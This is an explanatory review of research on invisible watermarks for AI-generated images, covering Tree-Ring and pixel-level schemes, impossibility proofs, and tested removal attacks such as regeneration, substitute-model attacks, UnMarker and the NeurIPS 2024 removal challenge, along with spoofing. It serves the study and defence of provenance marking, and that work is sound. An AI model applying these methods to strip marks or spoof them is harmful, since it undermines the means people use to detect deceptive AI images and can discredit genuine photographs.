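# Can AI image watermarks be made robust? The computer science research that doubts it

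## How image watermarks work, and the Tree-Ring design

An invisible image watermark is a signal hidden in a picture so that matching software, the detector, can recognise the picture later. Owners of photographs have long used watermarks to assert copyright. A company with an image generator can also mark every picture its model produces, so that anyone with access to the detector can tell that the picture came from that model. Google's watermarking system is called SynthID. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that China requires marks on AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act counts machine-readable watermarks among its transparency measures.

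An image watermark helps against deception only if it survives attempts to remove it. In 2023, two groups of computer scientists, one including Xuandong Zhao and the other including Mehrdad Saberi and Soheil Feizi, published working attacks and proofs that certain watermarks cannot survive. That year a third group proposed Tree-Ring, a different type of watermark that the Zhao group's proof does not cover.

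### Keys, detectors and errors

A watermarking scheme works in two stages. During embedding, software writes the mark into the image. During verification, a detector extracts a pattern from an image of unknown origin and compares it with a secret pattern or bit string called the key. Cao and colleagues use "key" more narrowly, for a cryptographic secret, and call the information that the mark carries, such as a model's name or a user's number, the "message". In the simple schemes that researchers usually attack, the key and the message are the same known string of bits.

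The extracted bits rarely match the key perfectly, because compression and resizing flip some of them. The detector therefore has to tolerate errors, but an unmarked image will also match part of the key by chance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, test several watermarks with a 32-bit key. Suppose the extractor returns 32 random bits from an unmarked photograph, each with an even chance of matching the key. On average, 16 will match. Of the 4,294,967,296 possible strings, 43,081,973 (1.0%) match the key in at least 23 places, so a detector that requires 23 matches raises a false alarm on about one unmarked image in a hundred. Requiring 24 would cut that rate to 0.35%, but the detector would then miss every marked image in which nine bits had flipped.

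Longer keys make it easier to choose a threshold. For a 96-bit key, Zhao and colleagues require 59 matches, which is 61% of the bits instead of 72%, and the probability that an unmarked image reaches that threshold by chance stays below 2%. These figures assume that the bits extracted from unmarked images are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. That may not be true of natural photographs, so a careful tester also runs the detector on a large batch of them and counts the false alarms.

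The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that the detector calls watermarked, and the miss rate is the share of watermarked images that it fails to recognise. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so a claim such as "95% detected" means little without the false positive rate. Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at 1% false positives. Another common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector scores a random marked image above a random unmarked one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use, so it can be close to 1 even for a detector that misses many images at a strict setting. Even a 1% false positive rate is not very strict, since a platform that screened a million genuine photographs would label 10,000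 of them as AI-made.

Someone who wants to remove a watermark has to defeat the detector while keeping the picture good. Zhao and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of the attacker's goal. Their attacker has marked images and plenty of computing power, but doesn't have the key, know the scheme or have access to the detector. They judge quality partly by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which falls as the average squared difference from the unmarked original rises. Crude edits, such as heavy compression or a large change in brightness, remove some marks but tend to fail on quality because the damage is easy to see.

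### Marks in the pixels

A pixel-level watermark slightly changes the pixels of a finished image. DwtDctSvd, the default watermark in the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion, uses classical signal processing. It separates brightness from colour, splits the brightness channel into frequency bands and blocks, and adjusts the main numbers that describe each block to encode bits.

RivaGAN, which Stable Diffusion also offers, uses neural networks instead of the hand-designed method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it for video in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention*. An encoder hides 32 or 64 bits in the frames, and a decoder reads them. Both are trained against two other networks, one trained to grade the picture quality and the other to remove the watermark.

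In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed a watermark to survive printing, so that a phone camera could read a web link from a poster. They trained an encoder and a decoder together, adding simulated perspective tilt, blur, colour shifts, noise and compression between the two. The encoder learned to embed 100 bits that could survive these distortions. Across 1,890 photographs of printed and displayed images, the decoder read an average of 98.7% of the bits correctly.

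StegaStamp, the most robust of these watermarks, also changes images the most. On ordinary photographs, Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 28.5 decibels for StegaStamp, 40.6 for RivaGAN and 39.4 for DwtDctSvd, where a higher figure means a smaller change. The scale is logarithmic, so the 12-decibel gap between StegaStamp and RivaGAN means that StegaStamp moves an image roughly four times as far from its original in L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two images' pixel values. They also saw blurring in StegaStamp's images.

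### A mark in the starting noise

A semantic watermark is added while the image is being generated, and it changes what the picture looks like but not what it depicts. The best-known example is Tree-Ring, which Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* in May 2023. It depends on how diffusion models make pictures.

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image and remove it. To make a new picture, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time, often over 50 steps, guided by the user's text prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four channels, which another network then expands to full size. The sampling method called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) adds no new randomness during these steps, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture. Running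 the steps in reverse therefore gives an estimate of the noise a picture started from.

Tree-Ring hides its key in that noise. The generator draws ordinary random noise and applies a Fourier transform to one channel. The transform expresses the grid as a sum of waves and lays out their strengths on a plane, with the broadest waves at the centre. The generator overwrites a disc of values around the centre with the key, a set of concentric rings that each hold a single value. Wen and colleagues draw these values from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution so that the altered noise still resembles what the model expects. The generator then transforms the plane back into noise and produces the image as usual, without any later edit to the pixels.

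To check an image, the detector runs DDIM backwards and arrives at an estimate of the starting noise. It does this without the prompt, which it does not have. It then applies the Fourier transform, reads off the values y inside the disc and compares them with the key k by computing

η = (1/σ²) Σ |yᵢ − kᵢ|²

where the sum runs over the disc and σ² is the variance of the recovered values. For an unmarked image those values should be plain Gaussian noise, and η then follows a known curve, the non-central chi-squared distribution. From that curve the detector obtains a p-value: the probability that unmarked noise would come as close to the key as this image did. The owner of the model can set the threshold wherever the tolerable rate of false alarms lies.

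Tree-Ring uses a key made of rings so that the watermark can withstand rotation. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle about the centre, which leaves rings around that centre unchanged. A key of another shape would end up out of place. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, compared Tree-Ring with HSQR, a later watermark that writes a square pattern like a QR code into the noise, and found that HSQR was vulnerable to rotation but Tree-Ring was not.

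The geometrical argument holds for the Fourier transform, but the detector must first run the diffusion model backwards, and the model may not process a rotated image the same way as an upright one. Yeh and colleagues found that even a small rotation moved the recovered pattern measurably away from the key.

### What the first tests found

Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring on Stable Diffusion images, both unedited and after six ordinary edits: rotation, JPEG compression, cropping with rescaling, blur, added noise and brightness changes. Averaged over all seven conditions, Tree-Ring reached an AUROC of 0.975, against 0.854 for RivaGAN and 0.702 for DwtDctSvd. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 69.4% of watermarked images, against 44.8% and 26.2% for the other two. Unedited images raise these averages, since the detectors recognised practically all of them. Over the six edits alone,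 the detection rate works out at about 64% for Tree-Ring and about 36% for RivaGAN. Tree-Ring therefore missed about a third of the edited images, at a threshold that few platforms would consider strict.

These edits happen to pictures in normal use. The comparison did not test any method designed to remove the mark, so its figures give little evidence of how well the mark would survive an adversary who used one.

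In *RingID*, Ci, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that part of Tree-Ring's success was also an accidental side effect of how it writes the key. The model needs real numbers as its starting noise, but overwriting the Fourier plane leaves noise with an imaginary part. Tree-Ring drops that part, which removes half of the energy in the marked region. A marked image therefore carries unusually weak noise at those frequencies, whatever the key looks like, and weak noise lies nearer to any key than full-strength noise. In a simplified case, Ci and colleagues derive a factor of √3/2, a 13% reduction in the expected distance.

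To see how much this mattered, they gave the noise recovered from unmarked images the same weakness, so that only the pattern could tell the two groups apart. The supplement to *RingID* reports the AUROC in each condition:

| Condition | Tree-Ring as designed | Accidental shift neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 0.935 | 0.728 |
| JPEG compression | 0.999 | 0.999 |
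| Crop and rescale | 0.961 | 0.746 |
| Blur | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Added noise | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Brightness | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.913 |

Under rotation and cropping, nearly half of the margin over guessing came from the accidental shift. The rings help under rotation, but less than their geometry would suggest. Ci and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the coarse grid, on which a circle becomes a jagged polygon, and partly to the concentration of the pattern's energy in the corners of the noise, which rotation cuts off. The source of the robustness hardly matters to a model owner who only needs a yes-or-no answer, but it may matter to an attacker. Arabi, Feuer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hidden in the Noise* that a systematic shift of this kind can also be used to attack the watermark.

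### Limits of the design

Wen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The model's owner has to generate images with DDIM, because the detector runs that method in reverse. Detection also needs the model's weights, so a newspaper or a court would have to ask the owner to check an image. As long as the weights stay private, the same restriction keeps attackers from testing their attacks against the detector. They also did not know how many different keys the scheme could support, which determines whether a company could give each customer a separate one.

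Ci and colleagues tested how well Tree-Ring can identify which key was used to mark an image, and it did poorly. With 32 keys in circulation, the detector matched 79% of unedited images to the right key. With 2,048 keys, it matched only 20%, and almost none after rotation. The accidental shift doesn't help identify the key, because every key produces the same shift. Tree-Ring as published can show that a picture came from a given model, but it is bad at identifying which customer made it.

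Yeh and colleagues go further and doubt the whole approach of hiding marks in the noise. They derive an upper limit on how far a change to the pixels can move the recovered pattern by multiplying worst-case growth factors, all larger than one, for running the model forwards and backwards. They conclude that detection is bound to amplify small disturbances, and they recommend a return to marks added after generation. The limit doesn't establish that amplification is inevitable. A worst-case factor caps the growth of a disturbance without showing that any typical disturbance grows, and a process and its exact inverse cannot both magnify the same change. Their measurements are more persuasive. Recovered patterns drift further from the key as edits get harsher, and a stricter threshold leaves less room for that drift. But marks added after generation are the most exposed to Zhao and colleagues'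 proof.

### Two meanings of "invisible"

Wen and colleagues call Tree-Ring invisible, meaning that a person looking at the picture sees no mark. The NeurIPS conference version of their paper, *Tree-Rings Watermarks*, kept "invisible" in its title but dropped "robust". Tree-Ring pictures score about as well as pictures with other watermarks on FID (Fréchet inception distance), a standard quality measure that compares a batch of generated images with real photographs. Ci and colleagues list an FID of 25.9 for Tree-Ring, 25.0 for DwtDctSvd and 24.5 for RivaGAN, where lower is better.

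Zhao and colleagues call a watermark Δ-invisible on an image if the distance between the marked and unmarked versions is at most Δ. Tree-Ring fails this test for any small Δ, so they call it a visible watermark. They illustrate this with a picture of an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park. With DwtDctSvd, the marked picture looks almost the same as the original. With Tree-Ring, the picture still shows an astronaut on a horse in the park, but it is plainly different because the model started from different noise.

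Both usages are reasonable and serve different needs. Someone who receives a Tree-Ring image has no unmarked version to compare it with, and one may never have existed. A photographer who wants to mark an existing picture cares a lot about the distance between the original and the marked copy, but cannot use Tree-Ring. To include Tree-Ring in their experiments, Zhao and colleagues had to generate new images from captions and prompts. Their proof uses the numerical definition. The smaller the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, the less noise an attacker has to add to prevent any detector from reliably telling which one the attacker started with.

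## What the impossibility proofs establish

Zhao and colleagues prove their limit with a regeneration attack. The attacker adds random noise to the marked image to destroy the evidence of the mark, then restores the quality by having a generative model rebuild a clean picture from the noisy one.

### Why no detector can recover the mark

Gaussian noise can make it hard to tell a marked picture from an unmarked version of it. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value in both, a detector given one of the noisy results must work out which version it came from. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so only the result's position along the line joining the two original versions helps to tell them apart. If those versions are an L2 distance of Δ apart, the task is equivalent to deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or an identical curve centred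 on Δ/σ. When σ is large compared with Δ, the curves mostly overlap, and even the best possible test is often wrong.

Rebuilding the picture doesn't help the detector, because the generative model works from the noisy image alone and its output cannot contain more information about the mark than that image did. The same is true of any filter the detector's owner applies afterwards.

Theorem 4.3 in Zhao and colleagues' paper turns this into a lower limit on the miss rate:

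miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − LΔ/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a value. Δ is the largest L2 distance between an image and its watermarked copy, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Many attackers add noise to a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels, and L is the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks the distance between the two versions. For noise added directly to the pixels, L is 1.

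Zhao and colleagues plot the case L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, where LΔ/σ is 0.86. At a 1% false positive rate, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Subtracting 0.86 leaves 1.46 after rounding, and Φ(1.46) is 0.93. Every detector, present or future, therefore misses at least about 93% of the marked images. Blind guessing at the same false positive rate would miss 99%. At a 10% false positive rate, every detector still misses at least 66%.

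The proof compares two known pictures, so the limit applies even to a detector that has both versions on file. However, the false positive rate in the formula is the rate for unmarked images that have gone through the same attack. A detector may still detect that someone has regenerated a picture, but it would then flag regenerated photographs as well.

### Why the rebuilt picture stays close to the original

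Theorem 4.4 deals with the quality of the image after the attack. Suppose that a denoiser, given noisy copies of the unmarked original, returns an image within a distance ξ of that original 99% of the time. Noisy copies of the marked picture are statistically hard to tell from noisy copies of the original, so the denoiser cannot fail much more often on them. In the worked case, its failure rate rises from 1% to at most about 7%. When it succeeds, the result is within ξ of the original, which the attacker has never seen.

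The theorem assumes a given quality of denoiser. Adding more noise increases ξ, and beyond some noise level no denoiser can return an image close to the original.

### From two pictures to whole distributions

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a similar limit for a regeneration attack that they call diffusion purification. Instead of comparing two versions of one picture, they compare all the images that carry a given key with all unmarked images. Their Theorem 1 reads:

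miss rate + false positive rate ≥ 1 − erf(√ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))))

Here ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the attacker adds more noise. The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average L2 distance between marked and unmarked images over all ways of pairing them.

The theorem uses the same fact about bell curves. If σ stands for √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ), the strength of the noise relative to what remains of the picture, the right-hand side becomes 1 − erf(W/(2√2 σ)), which is exactly the area shared by two bell curves of width σ whose centers are W apart. Saberi and colleagues apply this to each pair of images and average the results. With W = Δ and σ = 1.16Δ, the two error rates sum to at least about 0.67.

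At a 1% false positive rate, the theorem guarantees a miss rate of at least 66%, which is weaker than the 93% from Zhao and colleagues' formula. But it doesn't require each marked picture to have a near-identical unmarked version, so in principle it also applies to semantic watermarks.

Whether it is informative there depends on W, which takes a lot of computation to calculate. Saberi and colleagues instead measured the average distance between the marked and unmarked versions of an image, both in pixels and in the encoding of a neural network called VQGAN. The last column below gives the result of their theorem for the pixel distances, with the noise fixed at 1.16 times RivaGAN's distance.

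| Watermark | Average L2 distance, pixels | Average L2 distance, VQGAN encoding | Guaranteed sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 8.47 | 0.67 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 6.67 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 118.17 | 0.07 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 52.81 | 0.00 |

Noise that defeats every RivaGAN detector thus guarantees almost nothing against StegaStamp. For Tree-Ring, the guaranteed sum is zero to more than thirty decimal places, and matching the RivaGAN guarantee would take 28 times as much noise.

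Saberi and colleagues call their bound vacuous for Tree-Ring, but these measurements don't prove Tree-Ring safe. W uses the best possible pairing, so the average over any other pairing can overstate W but not understate it. The overstatement may be large here because the Tree-Ring images were new pictures made from short captions, and two pictures of the same subject differ in many ways unrelated to the key. The true W could be much smaller than 117.58, in which case the theorem would guarantee more errors than the table shows.

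Saberi and colleagues use the same reasoning in a second theorem, about detectors that look for traces of AI generation without any watermark. If adding noise of strength σ to such a detector's internal representation of an image never changes its classification, its AUROC cannot exceed ½ + ψ − ψ²/2, where ψ = erf(W/(2√2 σ)) and W is the distance between real and fake images in that representation. This limit falls as σ grows or as fakes become more like real images. When W equals σ, it is about 0.81. They tested this on face images from FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated videos, by training detectors to withstand different amounts of noise. The more noise a detector could withstand, the worse it separated real faces from fake ones.

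### How much noise the guarantee needs

In both theorems σ is the noise on each single value, whereas Δ and W add up differences over the whole picture. The images in Saberi and colleagues' tests have 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), RivaGAN's total of 4.19 means a typical change of less than 0.01 per value. (That scale fits because it gives a PSNR of 40.5 decibels, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues measured for RivaGAN.) The 93% guarantee would require noise of about 4.9 on every value, nearly five times the whole range from black to white. Hardly any detail would survive that, so for noise added to pixels the two theorems together don't guarantee both certain removal and a faithful picture. If an attack with much lighter noise succeeds, it is because real detectors are far weaker than the ideal one in the proof.

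An encoder could close the gap if it shrank the mark more than the picture. Zhao and colleagues describe an old type of mark stored in the least significant bit of each pixel. Rounding the pixels erases it, so L is 0. Neural encoders mainly capture what natural images have in common, so they may discard a mark that resembles random static. Zhao and colleagues report that such encoders substantially reduced L for every watermark they examined.

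But nobody has proved that L is small in general, and the VQGAN column in the table shows that it can be large. In that encoding, RivaGAN's distance doubles and StegaStamp's grows almost sevenfold. Encodings have different scales, so these ratios alone don't determine how much noise the attacker needs, but they show that L varies a lot between marks. The attacker also can't calculate L for a particular image, because that requires the unmarked version.

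A designer could also make L large on purpose. Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that cause large changes in the network's output. Zhao and colleagues accept that a watermark aligned with such a change would resist attacks that use neural encoders, but it would gain no protection against other attacks.

Strictly speaking, the theorem also doesn't cover the version of the attack that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and adds noise in the process. The amount of noise depends on the image, so in principle it could reveal whether the image had a watermark. Adding a fixed amount of extra noise would repair the proof.

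### An argument that also covers semantic watermarks

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (November 2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues gave an impossibility proof that doesn't use pixel distance. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as all changes below a certain size. Quality means how well an output answers the prompt, so an attacker who asked for a picture of a beach doesn't need to keep the beach in the marked image, since another equally good one will do.

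The proof assumes that the attacker has two tools. A "quality oracle" grades any output against the prompt, and a "perturbation oracle" makes a random change that has a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good output to any other in a feasible number of steps.

The attacker starts from the marked output, makes a random change and keeps it only if the quality has not dropped. Repeating this produces a random walk through the good outputs. After enough steps, the position of the walk no longer depends on where it began. The attacker's tools work independently of the key, so the final output is independent of the key too. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than an unrelated picture, so the chance of detection is the false positive rate.

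Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds with probability about (1 − false positive rate)/2. With 10% false positives and changes that preserve quality half the time, this is about 9/20. The factor of one half appears because the proof only requires the walk to work for starting outputs of at least median quality. If the walk works for nearly all outputs, the success rate approaches 1 minus the false positive rate. The number of changes the attacker must try grows with the number of steps it takes for the walk's position to become nearly independent of its starting point.

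The result covers Tree-Ring and every other semantic watermark. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked images, so the images that match any one key must be a small part of all the good answers to a prompt. The random walk therefore works whether the mark is in the pixels or in the starting noise. The attacker ends up with a different picture, which matters if they need that exact image but hardly matters if they only need a convincing picture of some scene. An attacker who already has an equally good generator without a watermark doesn't need the walk.

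Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on images, repainting random patches and using a model trained on human preferences to judge quality. The attack removed two watermarks with little loss of quality. Neither watermark was embedded in the starting noise, so the test supports the general method but doesn't show that it works against designs like Tree-Ring.

### Objections to the assumptions

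Zhang and colleagues discuss some weak points in their argument. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the walk cannot reach another acceptable output, but the generator cannot hide a watermark either. They defend the quality oracle by arguing that checking an output is usually no harder than producing it.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. They ran walks of up to 1,000 edits and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. If the edits had erased all trace of the starting text, the models would have been right half the time. The first model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. Automatic judges of quality were also unreliable. Against human verdicts, the best had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that combines two kinds of error and is 100% for a perfect judge.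 On average, the attacks removed 26% of the watermarks, but only about 10% once human reviewers had ruled out damaged texts.

They also doubt that the good outputs form one connected region. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits would probably mean passing through muddled texts that a strict judge would reject. They acknowledge that larger edits might skip those texts.

The results show that the proof's idealised walk is impractical for text, but an attacker doesn't need to complete it. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, although their origin remained recognisable. Human review lowered that estimate to 49%. An attacker would choose the method that works best, so the 10% average makes watermarks look safer than they are. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested three text watermarks and no images, with ten volunteer reviewers. They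 expect better automatic judges to help attackers.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects to the quality oracle for program code, where checking a modified program means running it and observing its behavior. Images hardly have this problem, since a person can judge a picture by looking at it.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) avoids the dispute by proving a limit that needs neither oracle. The limit applies when an attacker corrupts each symbol of the marked output independently. Regenerating an image changes neighbouring parts together, so the limit is probably less relevant to the attacks that matter most for images.

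### What remains possible

None of these proofs rules out weak watermarks, and some later work provides guarantees for them. *Spread them Apart* (2025) hides each bit in the difference between two secretly chosen pixels. Flipping the bit requires changing at least one of the two pixels by at least half that difference, so an edit that changes every pixel by less than this cannot erase the mark. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a mark that anyone could check without a secret key. The owner signs a numerical summary of the image and hides both the summary and the signature in the picture. This works only if the summary survives editing and nobody can find a different image with a matching summary. It also needs an ordinary watermark to carry the data, and that watermark remains vulnerable to regeneration.

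*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) contains the most relevant result for Tree-Ring's successors. Its scheme writes a code into the signs of the starting noise, then applies a secret rotation to the noise. Part of the rotation is fixed and part is new for each image. An attacker who doesn't know the rotation cannot tell which small changes would flip the most signs.

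Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker who changes the starting noise by a given amount does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker may learn to separate the permanent half of the scheme from the changing half and concentrate on one. The theorem holds even if the attacker sends the detector a large batch of queries beforehand, and it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

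The guarantee is relative to random noise, and enough random noise still removes the mark. In one test, random noise and a targeted attack, each about a quarter as large as the starting noise, both removed 8% of the marks. The theorem doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because their random walk can go any distance from the original picture.

Lee and Chang's proof doesn't cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. They expect that such an attacker could recover the secret rotation, but only with a number of queries on the order of the square of the noise's dimension, which is roughly 270 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also measure changes in the starting noise, whereas a real attacker changes pixels, and the detector then runs the diffusion model backwards to estimate that noise. Lee and Chang treat ordinary errors in this step as random noise, but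 their proof doesn't cover an attacker who exploits the step. Yeh and colleagues argue that it can amplify small changes. If so, a change that looks minor in the picture could be large when the detector runs its test.

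## What laboratory attacks found, and the designs made in reply

In practice an attacker only has to keep the picture good and defeat the detector the owner uses. Zhao and colleagues tested regeneration on 500 photographs and 500 images from Stable Diffusion. They marked copies with DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN, StegaStamp and a fourth pixel-level watermark, SSL, which hides its bits in the features a pre-trained neural network extracts from an image. They tried three versions of regeneration, two with autoencoders and one with a diffusion model, alongside five ordinary edits such as blur and JPEG compression.

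Regeneration removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks. At a strength that removed 98% of the RivaGAN marks, the rebuilt pictures still had a PSNR above 30 decibels. The autoencoders' pictures had a higher PSNR than the diffusion model's, although some looked blurrier, which PSNR barely reflects. Only the diffusion model with heavy noise removed the StegaStamp marks, which alter images much more than the others, and it also degraded the pictures. The theorems predict this, since a larger mark takes more noise to hide.

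Tree-Ring did far better. After regeneration, its detector still recognised between 99.4% and 100% of marked images at a 1% false positive rate. Zhao and colleagues concluded that research and industry should shift from pixel-level marks to semantic ones. However, they tested Tree-Ring against each kind of regeneration at one strength, compared with six for the pixel-level marks. Their results show that Tree-Ring withstands moderate regeneration, but not whether it would survive the heavy noise needed to remove StegaStamp's mark.

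### A substitute for the detector

Saberi and colleagues ran their own regeneration tests at three strengths, on 100 photographs and their marked counterparts. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Watermark | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| StegaStamp | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

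PSNR fell from 30–32 decibels after light regeneration to 24–25 after heavy regeneration, which Saberi and colleagues thought might alter pictures too much for some uses. The test set is large enough to distinguish 0.976 from 0.6, but too small to support firm conclusions about strict thresholds, because with 100 unmarked images a 1% false positive rate depends on a single picture.

For the two marks that held up, they developed a substitute-model attack. They trained their own classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images until it could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Then they made small changes to other images until the classifier misjudged them, and checked whether the real detector did too. Barely visible changes fooled Tree-Ring's detector, lowering its AUROC to 0.14. Reducing StegaStamp's detector to guessing took changes six times as large, which can be visible.

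An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than guessing. Erasing the mark completely would give 0.5, because marked and unmarked images would score alike. The result was lower because Saberi and colleagues also altered the unmarked images to look more like marked ones, and the unmarked image then got the higher score in 86% of pairs. A platform would mostly compare altered AI images with untouched photographs, so 0.14 probably overstates how badly its detector would do.

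The owner can also try to undo an attack. Saberi and colleagues regenerated the attacked images before running the detector, so that the added noise would remove the attacker's changes. This raised the AUROC for Tree-Ring from 0.035 to 0.891 when the attacker's changes were twice as large as those behind the 0.14 figure. When the changes were four times as large, the AUROC reached only 0.531.

They also tested the opposite attack, called spoofing. They obtained a marked picture of random noise and blended it into a genuine photograph, transferring enough of the mark to trigger the detector. The attack made every scheme they tested less reliable, though RivaGAN resisted it best. Such an attack could make an obscene image look like a company's output, or discredit a real photograph as AI-made.

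### Could a real attacker train the substitute?

Zhao and colleagues object that the substitute-model attack needs many queries to the target generator. Saberi and colleagues reply that an attacker can collect marked images from the internet, and they report that ordinary photographs worked as well as generated images for the unmarked half of the training set. Kassis and Hengartner (2024), in *UnMarker*, are not persuaded, because a company that marks every image never releases unmarked ones from its generator.

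An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, tested 26 attacks on three watermarks, Tree-Ring, StegaStamp and Stable Signature. Stable Signature builds the mark into the network that turns a diffusion model's compressed output into pixels. They used a strict false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives detection rates averaged over all the attack strengths they tried. The last column shows damage to the Tree-Ring pictures on a scale where 0.1 and 0.9 are the 10th and 90th percentiles of all attacked images.

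| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regeneration by diffusion model | 61% | 0.1% | 94% | 0.32 |
| Four regenerations in a row | 44% | 0% | 91% | 0.47 |
| Substitute model, unmarked images from the same generator | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Substitute model, ordinary photographs as unmarked images | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Substitute model, two users' marked images | 49% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.14 |
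| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% | 0.65 |

The attack failed completely when the unmarked images were photographs, contrary to what Saberi and colleagues report. An and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned to tell photographs from generated pictures and ignored the mark. But the attack worked without any unmarked images when the classifier learned to tell apart two users' pictures, which carried different marks. Kassis and Hengartner consider that unrealistic too, since they expect a company to put the same mark on every picture. The attack is therefore most plausible against a service that gives each customer a separate mark, as a company would have to do to trace a picture to its maker.

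The benchmark's results also contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings on regeneration. Even the mildest diffusion-model regeneration that An and colleagues tried pushed Tree-Ring's detection rate below 95%. The benchmark's stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. Kassis and Hengartner allowed 2% false positives and found that Tree-Ring's detector still caught 99% of regenerated images. The benchmark was not a hostile test, since its team included two of Tree-Ring's designers, Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein.

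Tree-Ring was also vulnerable because its detector first encodes the picture with the same network that the generator uses, and many generators use a public one. An attacker with that network can look for small changes to the picture that greatly disturb the encoding. At full strength, this attack removed nearly all the marks, while attacks built on other encoders left average detection at 89% or more. An and colleagues advise companies to keep their encoders private.

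### The removal challenge

StegaStamp was the most robust of the three marks in the benchmark, but none of those attacks was designed to target it. A competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference gave attackers the chance to design ones that were. Its organisers included members of all three groups behind the 2023 papers. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions, and that the top five teams removed the mark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping visual quality high.

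The NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge had two tracks of 300 images each, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In one track, contestants knew that the organisers had used a modified StegaStamp on half the images and a variant of Tree-Ring on the other half. In the other, they knew nothing about the methods. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entries, which left 3.7% of images detectable in the first track and 4.3% in the second, or about 11 and 13 images. Keeping the method secret therefore gave little protection. However, contestants could check their scores up to five times a day, an advantage many real attackers would lack.

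### Attacking the frequencies

Kassis and Hengartner's attack, UnMarker, needs no detector feedback, unmarked images or generative model. They argue that a detector has to find a robust mark in any picture, even after cropping or compression, and that individual pixel values vary too much between pictures to carry the mark reliably. They conclude that it must lie in the overall strengths of the picture's spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine detail. UnMarker disturbs those strengths while limiting the visible change, and it also crops the picture slightly.

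They tested seven schemes on 100 images each. Detection fell to 43% for StegaStamp, 40% for Tree-Ring and between 0% and 31% for the rest. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, the attacked StegaStamp and Tree-Ring images scored 0.08 and 0.10. Regeneration altered the images more, scoring 0.36 and 0.32, but removed almost none of the same marks. When the attack left out cropping, Tree-Ring's detector still found the mark in 98% of the images.

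A watermark can still be useful when its detector catches fewer than half of the marked images. Kassis and Hengartner call such a watermark useless because a coin toss would do as well, but a coin toss would also flag half of all genuine photographs. If half of a set of suspicious pictures were genuine and the other half were Tree-Ring images attacked with UnMarker, about 95% of the pictures flagged at the 2% false positive rate in their test would be AI-made. A positive result would therefore still be strong evidence that a picture was AI-made, though a negative result would say little about whether it was genuine, since 38% of the unflagged pictures would be AI-made too.

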